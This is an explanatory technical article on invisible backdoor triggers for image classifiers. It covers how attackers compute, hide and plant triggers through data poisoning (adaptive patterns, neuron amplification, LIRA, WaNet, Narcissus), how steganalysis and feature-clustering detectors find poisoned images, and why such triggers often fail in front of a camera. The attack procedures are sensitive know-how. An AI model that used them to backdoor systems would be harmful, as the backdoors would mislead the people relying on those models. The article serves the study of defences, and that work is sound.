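The results for the static pattern are erratic. With access to the training data, it succeeded 93.2% of the time with 8,000 poisoned samples but only 62.9% with 6,000, which is worse than with 4,000. Chance evidently had a large effect on each average. The adaptive pattern still did better at every sample count in both settings, so it clearly has an advantage on these signs, but the exact size of that advantage is uncertain.

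The test with separate images was also easier than it sounds, because the researchers had made the dataset six times larger by rotating, scaling and shifting the original photographs before dividing it. The attacker's pool may therefore contain altered copies of photographs in the victim's training set. An attacker who had to photograph their own signs would have images that matched the training set less closely.

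On simpler tasks, static patterns already worked so well that adaptive ones had little room to improve on them. With MNIST's handwritten digits, ten poisoned samples carrying a static pattern of a single step made the model classify a 0 as a 2 almost 100% of the time. The researchers attributed this to the digits' clean backgrounds, where even a tiny change is distinctive. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker poisoned the updates to an existing model, both static and adaptive patterns made it classify aeroplanes as birds more than 98% of the time.

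### Why the computed pattern is easier to learn

Training on a poisoned sample has to change the weights until the target label scores higher than the correct class. In the two-pixel example, the correct class still leads by 30 with the adaptive pattern and by 130 with the unlucky static pattern, so the weights have to change much less for the adaptive pattern. These changes can also disturb the rest of the model less, because the adaptive pattern relies on features that already count in favour of the target label.

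The victim model in the main tests was trained from scratch, so it had no learned weights when the poisoning began. The argument still holds if the victim ends up using roughly the same features as the surrogate. Then, as the victim learns what "Ahead only" signs look like, it also starts to respond to the fitted pattern, whereas it has to learn the static pattern from the poisoned samples alone.

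That makes the variety of the poisoned samples important. The separate pool averaged about 550 images per kind of sign, so 10,000 poisoned samples of one kind must have included each image many times. A model can fit such a set by memorising the images instead of learning the dots they share. Liao and colleagues gave this as the reason the static pattern lost 37 percentage points when the attacker had no training data, while the adaptive pattern lost only six.

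As the maximum change increased from 4 to 10, the adaptive pattern's success rose steadily, while the static pattern's went up and down. An adaptive pattern with a maximum change of 6 did about as well as a static one with 10. However, blurring the test images weakened the adaptive pattern far more than the static one.

The surrogate works because different networks trained for the same task tend to respond to similar patterns, as 2017 work on universal perturbations had shown. Liao and colleagues measured how much using a surrogate lowers the attack's success rate. They poisoned a model while it was receiving updates, with 10 poisoned samples for each batch of 128 images. When the attacker knew the training data, a pattern computed on the victim model itself succeeded 96.0% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a pattern from a surrogate. When the attacker did not know the data, the rates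 were 95.2% and 93.1%. The networks were all small and classified small images, so the gap could be larger between models that differ more.

An attacker who runs the training has less need for a computed pattern. In *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) made a pattern without using a model or gradients. They filled a small grid with random plus and minus signs, enlarged and mirrored it, and added it faintly to every image they wanted to poison. Their attacker was a dishonest cloud provider that trains the model for a customer. The attack succeeded almost 100% of the time on digits, small photographs and Belgian traffic signs, and clean accuracy fell by 0.7% to 2.4%. The fixed noise that Wei and colleagues planted in models from phone apps in 2025 supports the same conclusion.

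Wang and colleagues justified their choice with the universal approximation theorem, according to which a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but a victim's ordinary training may not find them from a few poisoned samples. A pattern fitted to the task helps training find them, though the attacker has to compute a new pattern for each pair of source class and target label.

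### Amplifying a single neuron

Li and colleagues, who hid text in the least significant bits, also built triggers from the inside of a trained model. They started with the last layer, which computes the score of each class as a weighted sum of the activations, or outputs, of the neurons in the layer before it:

$$s_t = \sum_i a_i\,W_{i,t} + b_t$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $W_{i,t}$ is its weight for the target label, and $b_t$ is a constant. The attacker picks the neuron with the largest weight for the target label. If that weight is 0.8, raising the neuron's activation from 0.5 to 5 adds 3.6 to the target's score. The researchers found that raising one neuron's activation was enough and that raising several at once was hard.

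The next step is to find a faint pattern that excites this neuron. The attacker starts from random noise $\delta_0$ and adjusts it to reduce a loss with two terms:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\; \mu\,\big|\,a(\delta) - 10\,a(\delta_0)\,\big| \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert \delta \rVert_p$$

The first term pushes the neuron's activation towards ten times its starting value, and the second keeps the pattern small. The two terms conflict because a stronger pattern activates the neuron more. Li and colleagues therefore gave the first term most of the weight for up to 2,000 rounds. They then reduced its weight to 0.001 and made smaller and smaller adjustments, so that the pattern shrank without losing all of its effect on the neuron.

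The researchers measured the perturbation's size in three ways. Limiting the L2 norm gives a faint pattern over the whole image. Limiting the L0 norm, the number of changed pixels, gives a few isolated dots. The procedure finds these pixels by repeatedly freezing the one that contributes least to activating the neuron. The L∞ norm is difficult to reduce directly, because lowering the largest value only makes another value the largest. The researchers therefore penalised every value above a ceiling, and lowered the ceiling by a tenth each time all the values fitted beneath it.

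Finally, the attacker adds the pattern to images of any class, relabels them and retrains the model. The 2019 results below are for CIFAR-10 with 5% of the whole training set poisoned. The clean model had an accuracy of 92.5%. The Trojaning attack of 2017 also excites chosen neurons but is not designed to hide the trigger.

| Trigger | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Neuron's activation before and after fitting |
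|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaning (visible) | 100% | 91.5% | 0.33 → 0.54 |
| L2-limited | 96.4% | 91.0% | 1.09 → 3.49 |
| L∞-limited | 99.5% | 91.2% | 0.01 → 0.22 |
| L0-limited | 99.8% | 91.2% | 0.30 → 1.09 |

The L2 and L0 versions raised the neuron's activation by a factor of three to four, although the target was ten. When the researchers added the patterns to 10,000 test images, the activation again rose about threefold on average. They concluded that the attack succeeded because of the amplified neuron. This is plausible, but they did not compare the patterns with random noise of the same size, which later attacks successfully used as a trigger without targeting any neuron.

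German traffic signs needed a stronger trigger than CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-10, triggers with an L2 norm below 5 succeeded more than 90% of the time, whereas on the signs, success passed 80% only at norms above 9. The model learned triggers made of a few dots fastest, within a few epochs, while the L2-limited ones took more than ten.

Not all of these triggers can fairly be called invisible. On traffic signs, the L2-limited trigger scored 0.991 on PASS, the aligned similarity score, where 1 means identical. The L∞-limited trigger scored 0.890, slightly below the 0.892 of the visible Trojaning trigger. The paper's figures for the size of its L∞ triggers are inconsistent, so the similarity scores are a better guide to how visible they are.

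The attacker needs more control here than in Liao and colleagues' weakest setting, because computing the pattern requires a trained model's weights and planting it requires retraining that same model. Li and colleagues said the attacker could do without the original training data, but in their experiments they poisoned images taken from it.

### Training the trigger and the model together

All these attacks set the pattern before the victim model starts learning it. An attacker who controls all of the training can instead update the pattern and the model together. The attacker trains a second network, the generator, which produces a trigger for each image it is given, while the classifier learns to respond to the generator's latest triggers.

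The two researchers behind WaNet had used a generator a year earlier, in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020). They wanted every image to have its own trigger, for the same reason as the designers of ISSBA a year later. A generator left to itself could satisfy the classifier with one pattern for everything, so they added a diversity loss:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert}{\lVert g(x) - g(x') \rVert}$$

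Here $g(x)$ and $g(x')$ are the triggers for images $x$ and $x'$. If two different images receive almost the same trigger, the denominator is close to zero and the loss becomes very large.

Even if each image has a different trigger, one image's trigger could still work on another, as it did for the faces in the ISSBA experiments. The training therefore includes images that carry another image's trigger and keep their correct labels. The classifier learns to give the target label only when the trigger belongs to the image it is on. These triggers are not faint, and Nguyen and Tran later counted their own attack among those that people can easily spot.

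Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, made the generator's output faint as well. The generator adds a small change $g(x)$ to the image, and the L∞ norm of that change may not exceed a limit $\varepsilon$. The classifier minimises this loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+g(x)),\,t\big)\Big], \qquad \lVert g(x)\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

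This is the same two-part sum that describes any backdoor training, except that the generator adjusts $g$ to reduce the second part while the classifier adjusts its weights $\theta$ to reduce both. Training shifts the generator towards changes that the current classifier easily recognises, and makes the classifier more sensitive to those changes. Because each adapts to the other, the changes can be much smaller than a pattern fitted to a finished model.

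Training both networks at every step was unstable. If the generator succeeded too early, the classifier stopped improving on clean images. Doan and colleagues therefore updated the triggers only once per epoch for the first 50 epochs, then froze the generator and trained the classifier alone. In their 2021 tests, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on MNIST, CIFAR-10, the German traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, and accuracy on clean images was the same as WaNet's or slightly higher.

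In a harder version of the attack, a triggered image of any class should receive the label of the next class in the list. This succeeded only 59% of the time on Tiny-ImageNet, about the same as the model's 58% accuracy on clean images. The model has to recognise the correct class before it can pick the next one, so this type of backdoor can hardly be more accurate than the model itself.

Their limit of 0.005, with pixel values between 0 and 1, equals about 1.3 steps out of 255. An ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so saving the triggered image rounds each change to one step or, if it is below half a step, to nothing. Success measured on unrounded values may overstate how well the same trigger works in a saved file.

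In LIRA, the attacker has complete access to the victim model, including its structure and training, and delivers the finished model to the customer. The usual poisoning rate means little because the classifier is trained on both a clean and a triggered copy of every training image. The attacker must also keep the generator and run it on each new image to activate the backdoor.

### Bending the image instead of adding to it

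WaNet's trigger slightly shifts the existing contents of an image instead of adding a pattern. The attacker lays a four-by-four grid of points over the image and gives each point a small random shift, less than a pixel on average. Smooth interpolation between the points then gives every pixel its own shift. Each pixel in the warped image takes its colour from the shifted position in the original, or from a blend of neighbouring pixels where that position falls between them.

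The warp changes nothing in a clear sky, because the neighbouring pixels have the same colour. At a sharp edge between black and white, a shift of a quarter of a pixel changes a value by about 64 steps. The attacker uses the same warp every time, but the changes in pixel values follow the outlines of each picture. This is how a trigger that people tend to overlook can have an L∞ norm of 0.35, as WaNet did in the 2026 measurements of Tajalli and colleagues.

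This warp does not depend on the classifier, which learns to respond to it during training. About 10% of the images in training carry the secret warp and the target label, while another 20% carry distorted versions of that warp and keep their correct labels. Nguyen and Tran trained eight models on CIFAR-10, each with a different random warp, and the attack success rate averaged 99.4%, varying by about 0.2 points.

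In 2021, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98.8% on German traffic signs. The models still labelled images with other warps correctly 93.6% and 98.0% of the time, close to their accuracy on clean images, so they had learned to recognise one particular warp. The attacker does not need to calculate gradients, but must control training to add the correctly labelled images with other warps.

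### Fitting a trigger to correctly labelled images

In their usual form, these attacks give the poisoned samples wrong labels. Clean-label attackers keep the correct labels and often distort the images to make their real content harder to learn from. Abbasi and colleagues trace this approach to 2019 work by Turner and colleagues, who distorted images with adversarial perturbations or a generative model.

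Narcissus, which Zeng, Pan and colleagues introduced in 2022, puts the perturbation to the opposite use. The attacker looks for a pattern that makes pictures of the target class look even more typical of it to a surrogate model $f_s$:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{target class}} \ell\big(f_s(x+\delta),\,t\big), \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The attacker adds this pattern to a few pictures of the target class and leaves the labels alone. Because the pattern appears with the correct label during training, the victim's model learns to treat it as strong evidence for that class. If the pattern is later added to a picture of something else, it can outweigh what that picture shows.

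With the two-pixel classifier, this method would produce the same pattern as the adaptive algorithm, (−10, 10), because there are only two classes and only one direction favours the target. With 43 kinds of sign, the patterns differ because Liao and colleagues' pattern leads from one chosen class to another, whereas a Narcissus pattern has to favour the target over all other classes. The attacker therefore needs no pictures from the victim's other classes and can train the surrogate on public images of a similar kind, then adjust it with examples of the target class. This attacker needs less than any other in this section, only some pictures of one class and the chance to alter a few of them.

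Hidden Backdoor, by Saha and colleagues, uses poisoned training images that look normal. According to Wang and colleagues, it slightly changes clean images until a network's second-to-last layer responds to them as it would to images with a visible patch. The attacker still has to show the patch to activate the backdoor.

### Computing the trigger when the model is already in use

More recent attacks do part of the calculation after training. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) reverses the idea behind Hidden Backdoor, using faint noise in place of a visible patch. Feng and colleagues activated their backdoor with triggers other than the one they used to plant it. In both cases, the exact pixel changes in the poisoned samples no longer determine how the trigger looks in use, so a defender who finds those samples has not necessarily found the trigger.

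The 2025 survey by Abbasi and colleagues includes attacks that combine the two steps. AdvTrojan (2021) needs both a poisoned model and a perturbation computed for the input. The survey also lists AnyDoor (2024), which uses a universal perturbation to steer models that handle both images and text, without interfering with their training. Because it plants nothing in the model, AnyDoor is closer to an ordinary adversarial perturbation than to a backdoor, much like Liao and colleagues' pattern at a maximum change of 40.

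Some attackers need no access to the training data or the training procedure. ONEFLIP, a 2025 attack that Abbasi and colleagues describe, implants a backdoor by changing a single bit in a model that is already running. This requires the ability to alter the memory of the machine running the model, rather than the ability to add a few pictures to a dataset.

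## Can people or software find the poisoned images before training?

An attacker who supplies poisoned images gives the dataset's owner a chance to find them before training. Two rates describe how well an inspection works. The detection rate is the share of poisoned images it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean images it flags.

### What people notice

In 2021, Nguyen and Tran tested whether people could spot images altered by WaNet's slight warp. They mixed 25 German traffic signs with a warped copy of each. After learning how the attack works, 40 people judged whether each of the 50 pictures was genuine. They accepted 38.6% of the warped signs as genuine and rejected 17.4% of the untouched ones. Older triggers were much easier to see, and participants accepted only 8.7% of the signs with a pasted patch and less than 3% of those with a watermark, stripes or a fake reflection.

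Participants caught 61% of the warped signs, when guessing would have caught half. The warp left one round sign not entirely round and gave another sign a slightly curved edge, so it is hard to see but not invisible. Half the pictures in the test were warped, and finding poisoned images would be harder in a real dataset, where they would make up a smaller share. If 10% of a training set were warped, the same people would flag about 22 images in every 100, and only six of those would be poisoned.

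*Poison Ink* (2021) tested 30 volunteers who knew about backdoor attacks. They saw a clean picture next to its poisoned copy and had to choose the clean one. With an LSB trigger, they chose wrongly 51.7% of the time on ImageNet and 43.3% on CIFAR-10, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With the paper's own trigger, which a network hides along the edges of objects, the error rates were 53.3% and 46.7%. The volunteers did better against a faint checkerboard pattern, choosing wrongly 38.3% and 16.7% of the time.

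The paper reports 1,500 answers per method, but all these rates are exact multiples of 1/60, so each may be based on only about 60 answers. The margin of error would then be about 13 percentage points. Still, someone inspecting a training set has no original to compare with, so LSB changes should be at least as hard to spot there. They can also be too faint for the classifier to detect. In the same experiments, the LSB trigger succeeded only 14.9% of the time on CIFAR-10.

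### The label next to the picture

Both tests asked about the picture alone. In dirty-label poisoning, a reviewer can also look for wrong labels, without knowing anything about the trigger.

These wrong labels are concentrated in the target class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If an attacker poisons 1% of the whole set by giving 500 images from other classes the target label, one in eleven images with that label is mislabelled. A reviewer who looks at 50 random images with that label has a 99% chance of seeing at least one of the poisoned images, compared with about 39% if the 50 are drawn from the whole set. Ordinary labelling mistakes will cause some false alarms, but they are less likely to be concentrated under a single label.

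Clean-label attacks leave no wrong labels to find, but they are harder to make work. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested four of them against a threshold of 80% attack success. All four passed on CIFAR-10, but for COMBAT the researchers poisoned half of the target class, or 5% of the whole set. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have more classes, three of the four missed the threshold in every configuration tested.

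A correct label doesn't make the trigger harder to see. SIG, one of those four attacks, overlays stripes on the image. Nguyen and Tran's participants accepted only 2.7% of the striped signs as genuine, and volunteers in the *Poison Ink* study identified every striped picture.

### Statistical traces in the last digits

Software can look for changes that people cannot see. Steganalysis, the detection of hidden messages, works well on simple LSB replacement because replacing the last binary digit of a pixel value can only change it to the other value in a fixed pair. For example, 138 can become 139 and 139 can become 138, but 138 never becomes 137 and 139 never becomes 140.

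Suppose part of an image contains 60 values of 138 and 20 of 139. If a random message replaces the last binary digit of every value, about half of the 138s become 139 and about half of the 139s become 138, so both counts end up near 40. The table also shows a second pair and a message that uses only half the values.

| Pixel value | Original count | Message in half the values | Message in every value |
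|---|---|---|---|
| 138 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| 139 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 140 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| 141 | 30 | 40 | 50 |

Pak (2013), in *IDC Lecture 15*, gives the general rule. If the message uses a share $q$ of the values, the expected new count of an even value is:

$$n'_{2i} = \left(1-\tfrac{q}{2}\right) n_{2i} + \tfrac{q}{2}\, n_{2i+1}$$

The total for each pair stays the same, so a defender can work out the evened-out count $e_i$ from the suspect image alone, as half of the pair's total. The test that Westfeld and Pfitzmann (2000), in *Attacks on Steganographic Systems*, introduced then measures how far the image is from perfectly even pairs:

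$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(n_{2i}-e_i)^2}{e_i}$$

For the two pairs in the table, the result is 18 in the original image, 4.5 when the message uses half the values, and 0 when it uses all of them. An unusually low value suggests a hidden message. The defender doesn't need the original image or the message, but has to suspect LSB replacement in particular.

*Securing LSB embedding against structural steganalysis* (2020) reports that the test works well on messages written into consecutive pixels but finds scattered messages only when they use nearly every pixel. *LSB Matching Steganalysis Based on Patterns of Pixel Differences and Random Embedding* (2017) reports that another test, RS analysis, can detect messages as sparse as 0.03 bits per pixel. The same paper describes LSB matching, which lets an attacker avoid the pairing. When a value needs a different last binary digit, the method raises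 or lowers it by one at random, so 138 can become either 137 or 139.

*Adaptive Fuzzy Logic-Based Steganographic Encryption Framework* (2026) found that the pair test flagged 100% of images with LSB replacement at every message length, while RS analysis flagged 80% to 92% of those with plain one-digit replacement. The 100% result is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, since a test that flagged every image would also achieve it. Small images are also harder to test, because a 32-by-32 colour image has an average of only 12 values for each of the 256 possible levels, so chance alone can make a pair look even or uneven.

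The trigger that Li and colleagues built in 2019 has a more obvious weakness because its text fills the last binary digit of every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image. Those digits are identical in every poisoned image, whereas two unrelated photographs should match on only about half of them. A defender who compared the last digits across the dataset would find the poisoned images at once and could even read the hidden word "Apple".

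Networks that hide messages, such as ISSBA's encoder, leave subtler traces, which defenders look for with other networks. *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight detectors on 12 hiding methods. It rated them by F1 score, which falls with missed images and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. On one photograph collection, the best two detectors averaged 0.996 and 0.997 for hidden pictures, and 0.968 and 0.969 for hidden text. The same two detectors scored 0.997 and 0.999 on images from the hiding method DeepMIH, even though those images closely matched the originals, with a PSNR of 44 decibels.

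Those results come from detectors tested on the same hiding method and kind of photograph they were trained on. Sun and colleagues found that performance fell sharply on unfamiliar methods or photographs, so a defender has to guess roughly how the attacker hid the message. The benchmark also used equal numbers of clean and altered images. In a dataset with 1% poisoned images, a detector that misclassifies about 3% of both clean and poisoned images would flag about three clean images for every poisoned one it catches.

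### Unnatural fine detail

In 2021, Zeng and colleagues built a frequency detector that requires less guesswork about the trigger. They copied clean photographs and damaged the copies with random blocks, noise, shadows or a faint overlay of another photograph. They converted all the images to spatial frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, then trained a network to tell the damaged copies from the originals.

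Across CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and a collection of celebrity faces, the detector found 98.5% of triggered images on average. Converting images to frequencies made a large difference. On CIFAR-10, the detector found at least 99.99% of the images with Li and colleagues' L2-limited and L0-limited triggers. A comparison network given pixel values instead found 56% of the images with L2-limited triggers and none of those with L0-limited triggers.

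The false-alarm rate was highest on traffic signs, at about 12%. The accuracy figures imply rates of about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on faces. The defender also needs clean images similar to those under inspection. When the researchers applied the CIFAR-10 detector to traffic signs, it still caught at least 96% of the images carrying each trigger, but it also flagged about 63% of the clean signs. Further training on 100 clean signs and 100 damaged ones cut false alarms to about 17% for most triggers, but detection of the Blended watermark fell from 96% to 46%.

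The researchers made their smoother trigger by computing a shared pattern from a trained model's gradients, much as Liao and colleagues had done, but they filtered out high frequencies at each step. With 10% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, this trigger succeeded 97.3% of the time. Triggers made by filtering a ready-made pattern succeeded 75.5% of the time on average.

The detector needed further training on examples of the smooth trigger to catch it. It then distinguished clean from triggered images with 82.5% accuracy and found 89.4% of images with other filtered patterns that it had not seen. Removing the flagged images from the training set reduced the attack's success rate to 18.0%. When the further training used one of the simpler filtered patterns instead, the detector learned to recognise that pattern but missed the others.

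*Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) argued that the smooth triggers were visible and proposed changing only the frequencies the model is most sensitive to. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) added a penalty for any difference between the frequencies of the clean and poisoned images.

### Clusters inside a class

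The remaining checks examine how a trained model represents the images. The defender trains a model on the suspect dataset, knowing that it may learn the backdoor, and records the features the model computes for every training image. The model may give the target label to both a triggered "No entry" sign and a genuine "Ahead only" sign, but for different reasons, so their features may form separate groups.

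Activation clustering divides the features of each class into two clusters and looks for a class that splits unusually well. Spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Madry introduced in 2018, uses the direction $v$ along which the features of a class vary most. It gives each image a score and removes those with the highest:

$$\text{score}_i = \big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the image's feature vector and $\bar h$ is the class average. If a share $p$ of the class is poisoned and the trigger shifts the poisoned images' features by a distance $d$, the variance in the direction of the shift grows by $p(1-p)d^2$. Adding 1 to the variance requires a shift of 2 when half the class is poisoned, but about 6 when 3% is. Small amounts of poison are therefore harder to find unless the model responds very strongly to the trigger.

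Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) exploited this weakness in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. Their Adap-Blend attack blends a watermark into some training images but gives only half of them the target label, leaving the rest correctly labelled. The model therefore cannot rely on the watermark alone and has to combine it with the content of the picture. The attack also cuts the watermark into 16 pieces and adds a random half of them to each of these images, more faintly than in the full watermark used at test time.

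The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with 150 poisoned samples carrying the target label (0.3% of the standard training set). Each pair of figures gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate. SCAn and SPECTRE are newer checks, from 2021, that model the normal variation in features more carefully.

| Trigger | Attack success before cleaning | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE |
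|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 99.9% | 100% / 7.1% | 98.0% / 4.2% | 99.1% / 3.5% | 100% / 0.2% |
| Blended (watermark) | 89.0% | 0% / 0% | 53.8% / 4.4% | 0% / 0% | 96.4% / 0.2% |
| ISSBA (hidden string) | 95.3% | 0% / 0% | 63.5% / 4.3% | 91.8% / 0.9% | 100% / 0.2% |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 0% / 0% | 13.3% / 4.5% | 0% / 1.2% | 6.9% / 0.5% |

ISSBA's trigger differs from image to image, but SPECTRE still found every poisoned sample. Even spectral signatures found enough of them that retraining reduced the attack's success rate to 1.1%. Adap-Blend got past all four checks, but its attack succeeded less often. It was also much less stealthy with 1,000 poisoned samples than with 150.

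That may explain why the results in *RPP* (2026) differ. In its tests, activation clustering found 88.0% of Adap-Blend's poisoned samples and spectral signatures found 83.6%, with false-alarm rates of 8% to 9%. The same methods found only about half of ISSBA's poisoned samples.

Some earlier evidence that poisoned images evade detection is weaker than it looks. Nguyen and Tran found that spectral signatures could not separate their warped images from clean ones, but they had controlled the model's training. In 2026, Yang and colleagues planted the warp by poisoning only the CIFAR-10 training data, and five of nine detectors found at least 90% of the poisoned samples. *Poison Ink* reports that activation clustering found 0.02% of its poisoned images and flagged 98.4% of the clean ones, so the method separated the two groups almost perfectly but removed the wrong one. This probably happened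 because activation clustering usually treats the smaller cluster as the poison, and with 10% of the whole set poisoned, the target class contains about as many poisoned images as clean ones.

### Unseen triggers in 2026

Yang and colleagues ran the widest of these recent comparisons, testing nine detectors against 12 attacks. On every dataset, each of the eight existing detectors missed more than a fifth of the poisoned samples for at least one attack. Success on one dataset also did not reliably carry over to another. AGPD, a 2025 detector that examines the model's gradients, found 98.4% of ISSBA's poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 but none on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet.

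The detector SCR uses 30 verified clean images per class. For each suspect image, it finds the weighted average of the clean images' features that is closest to the suspect's features. It then subtracts that average, leaving the part of the suspect's features that the clean images don't account for. If the remainders of many images in a class point in the same direction, and much more strongly than in other classes, SCR flags the images whose remainders extend far in that direction.

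SCR found at least 98% of the poisoned samples in every test, including those from ISSBA, WaNet and Adap-Blend. Its average false-alarm rate was 2.0% on CIFAR-10, 0.4% on CIFAR-100 and 0.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, and it flagged nothing in unpoisoned datasets. Even the 0.4% rate on CIFAR-100 would amount to about 210 of the target class's 500 clean images if all the false alarms fell in that class. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the target class was 93.0% after cleaning and retraining, compared with 95.3% when the researchers removed exactly the poisoned samples.

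The defender also has to verify 300 images for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. SCR assumes a single target label because it finds the suspicious class by comparing it with the others. An attacker who poisons every class, as *Poison Ink* did in one experiment, would undermine that comparison. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work.

### Which kinds of stealth have researchers demonstrated?

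Tests with volunteers support the 2019 claim by Li and colleagues that invisible triggers make detection substantially more difficult, but only for people who see just the picture. Li and colleagues assumed the same was true for software, which the results for ISSBA contradict. Abbasi and colleagues wrote in their 2025 survey that many classical data checks have trouble with sample-specific triggers. This is true of activation clustering but not of SPECTRE. Adap-Blend shows that a small number of poisoned images can be hard to distinguish from clean ones inside the model, but its trigger is a fainter version of a watermark that people spotted almost every time, and its poisoned images still have wrong labels.

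Narcissus, a clean-label attack, comes closest to combining the different kinds of stealth, because its poisoned images have correct labels and only small pixel changes. In the *RPP* comparison, spectral signatures found 12.1% of its poisoned samples and activation clustering found 9.3%. Another defence, ASSET, found 92.1%, with a false-alarm rate of 4.3%. Neither of the tests with human viewers included Narcissus, so its invisibility to people is inferred from the limit on its pixel changes.

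## Why do invisible triggers usually fail in front of a camera, and which ones do not?

Even if the poisoned samples pass every inspection, the attacker still has to activate the backdoor, and many models take their images straight from a camera. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, express a common view that noise-like triggers spread across a whole picture are "practically impossible to realize physically". They do not test this claim. Their experiments use hats, sunglasses and other accessories, which they pasted into pictures digitally.

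That view rests on three difficulties, and an attacker who overcomes one may still face another. The attacker may have no way to edit an image after the camera has taken it. A sample-specific trigger has to be computed from the photograph it will be hidden in, which does not exist beforehand. Printing, lighting, viewing angle, resampling and sensor noise all change a pattern before it reaches the model.

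### Where an attacker can submit a file

Researchers normally measure an attack's success rate by adding the trigger to a digital image and passing the edited file to the model. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, objected that this assumes the attacker can access the image pipeline of a running system. Guo and Qian (2023), in *Physical Invisible Backdoor Based on Camera Imaging*, made the same objection about face recognition and self-driving cars, where an outsider cannot edit the image between the camera and the model.

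The assumption is reasonable when a system accepts uploads. The 2025 study of Android apps by Wei and colleagues suggests which models might be exposed this way. Some of the image classifiers they attacked recognised pneumonia or retinal diseases, where the picture may well arrive as a saved file. Others recognised banknotes, flowers and rotten fruit, which users are more likely to photograph on the spot. The researchers tested the models on edited pictures but did not examine how each app obtains its pictures.

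One of those edited pictures shows a rifle, which a backdoored model labels a mobile phone when the file contains the hidden string. Wei and colleagues also describe a smart camera that detects weapons and makes the same mistake when a trigger appears in the scene, but they did not test this with a camera.

### A trigger for a photograph that does not exist yet

ISSBA's encoder computes its pixel changes from the image that will carry them. An attacker who uploads a file has that image, but an attacker standing in front of a camera can't know it in advance, because nobody can predict the pose, background and lighting pixel by pixel. LIRA and the input-aware attack have the same problem, since their generators must process each new image.

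This matters less if a trigger made for one image also works on others. ISSBA's pixel changes still worked when moved from one face to another, though they usually failed when moved between ImageNet photographs. An attacker might therefore be able to prepare the changes in advance for a system that aligns and crops faces.

An attacker can use a fixed pattern, such as the shared perturbation that Liao and colleagues computed, without knowing what the photograph will contain. However, the pattern covers the whole image, and printing it on a traffic sign leaves the road and trees behind the sign unchanged.

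The attacker can also add the trigger to a digital picture, print it and hold the print up to the camera. The encoder then has a known picture to work with, but the classifier must still detect the pixel changes after the picture has been printed and photographed.

### From paper to pixel values

Printing an image and then photographing it changes its pixel values. The printer turns the values into ink, the ink reflects whatever light falls on it, and the lens projects the result onto the sensor from a particular distance and angle. As Guo and Qian explain, each point on the sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour. Software estimates the other two colours from neighbouring points, so two thirds of the colour values in a photograph are estimates. The camera then corrects the colours and compresses the file.

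Finally, the system crops out the object and resizes it. If a sign takes up 320 by 320 pixels of the photograph and the model's input is 32 by 32, each input value may blend about 100 camera pixels.

The hidden text of 2019, stored in the last binary digits, shows how little disturbance it takes to destroy a message. Assume a perfect printer, perfect alignment and unchanged lighting, so that only random sensor noise remains. The noise moves each pixel value by a random amount with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ steps, and the camera rounds the result to a whole number. A last digit keeps its value only if the rounded change is even. For example, 138 can become 136 or 140 and still end in a binary 0, but 137 and 139 end in a 1. If the noise follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and $\sigma$ is at least 0.5, the share of digits that keep their value is very nearly:

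$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{\pi}\,e^{-\pi^2\sigma^2/2}$$

With noise of half a step, about 69% of the digits keep their value. The share falls to 50.5% with one step and 50% with two, the same as a coin toss. Even at half a step, only about 5% of the eight-bit characters would survive intact. The signed trigger of Ngo and colleagues would almost certainly fail, because it needs every bit to be correct.

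However, a classifier that had learned the right positions could in principle still respond to a text that no decoder could read, by adding up the consistent half-step shifts that the text causes. Over the 3,072 values, these shifts total about 1,536 steps. Random noise of two steps per value largely cancels out and typically adds up to only about 111 steps.

Misalignment does more damage because the text raises some values and lowers their neighbours irregularly. If the picture lands one pixel to the side, these shifts no longer fall where the network was trained to detect them, and its total response to them is near zero. Resizing can erase regular patterns too. The static dots of Liao and colleagues raise one pixel in each two-by-two block by 10 steps. Averaging each block into a single pixel replaces the dots with an even brightening of 2.5 steps.

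### Moving a patch by three pixels

Position matters even for a visible trigger. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, planted a backdoor in CIFAR-10 classifiers using a black and grey square of three by three pixels in one corner. The attack success rate was 100% with the square in its original place, but fell below 50% when the square was moved two or three pixels in the test images. Three pixels is nearly a tenth of the width of these 32-pixel images, and ordinary differences in framing can easily exceed that. Darkening the grey part of the square also reduced success sharply, while lightening it made little difference.

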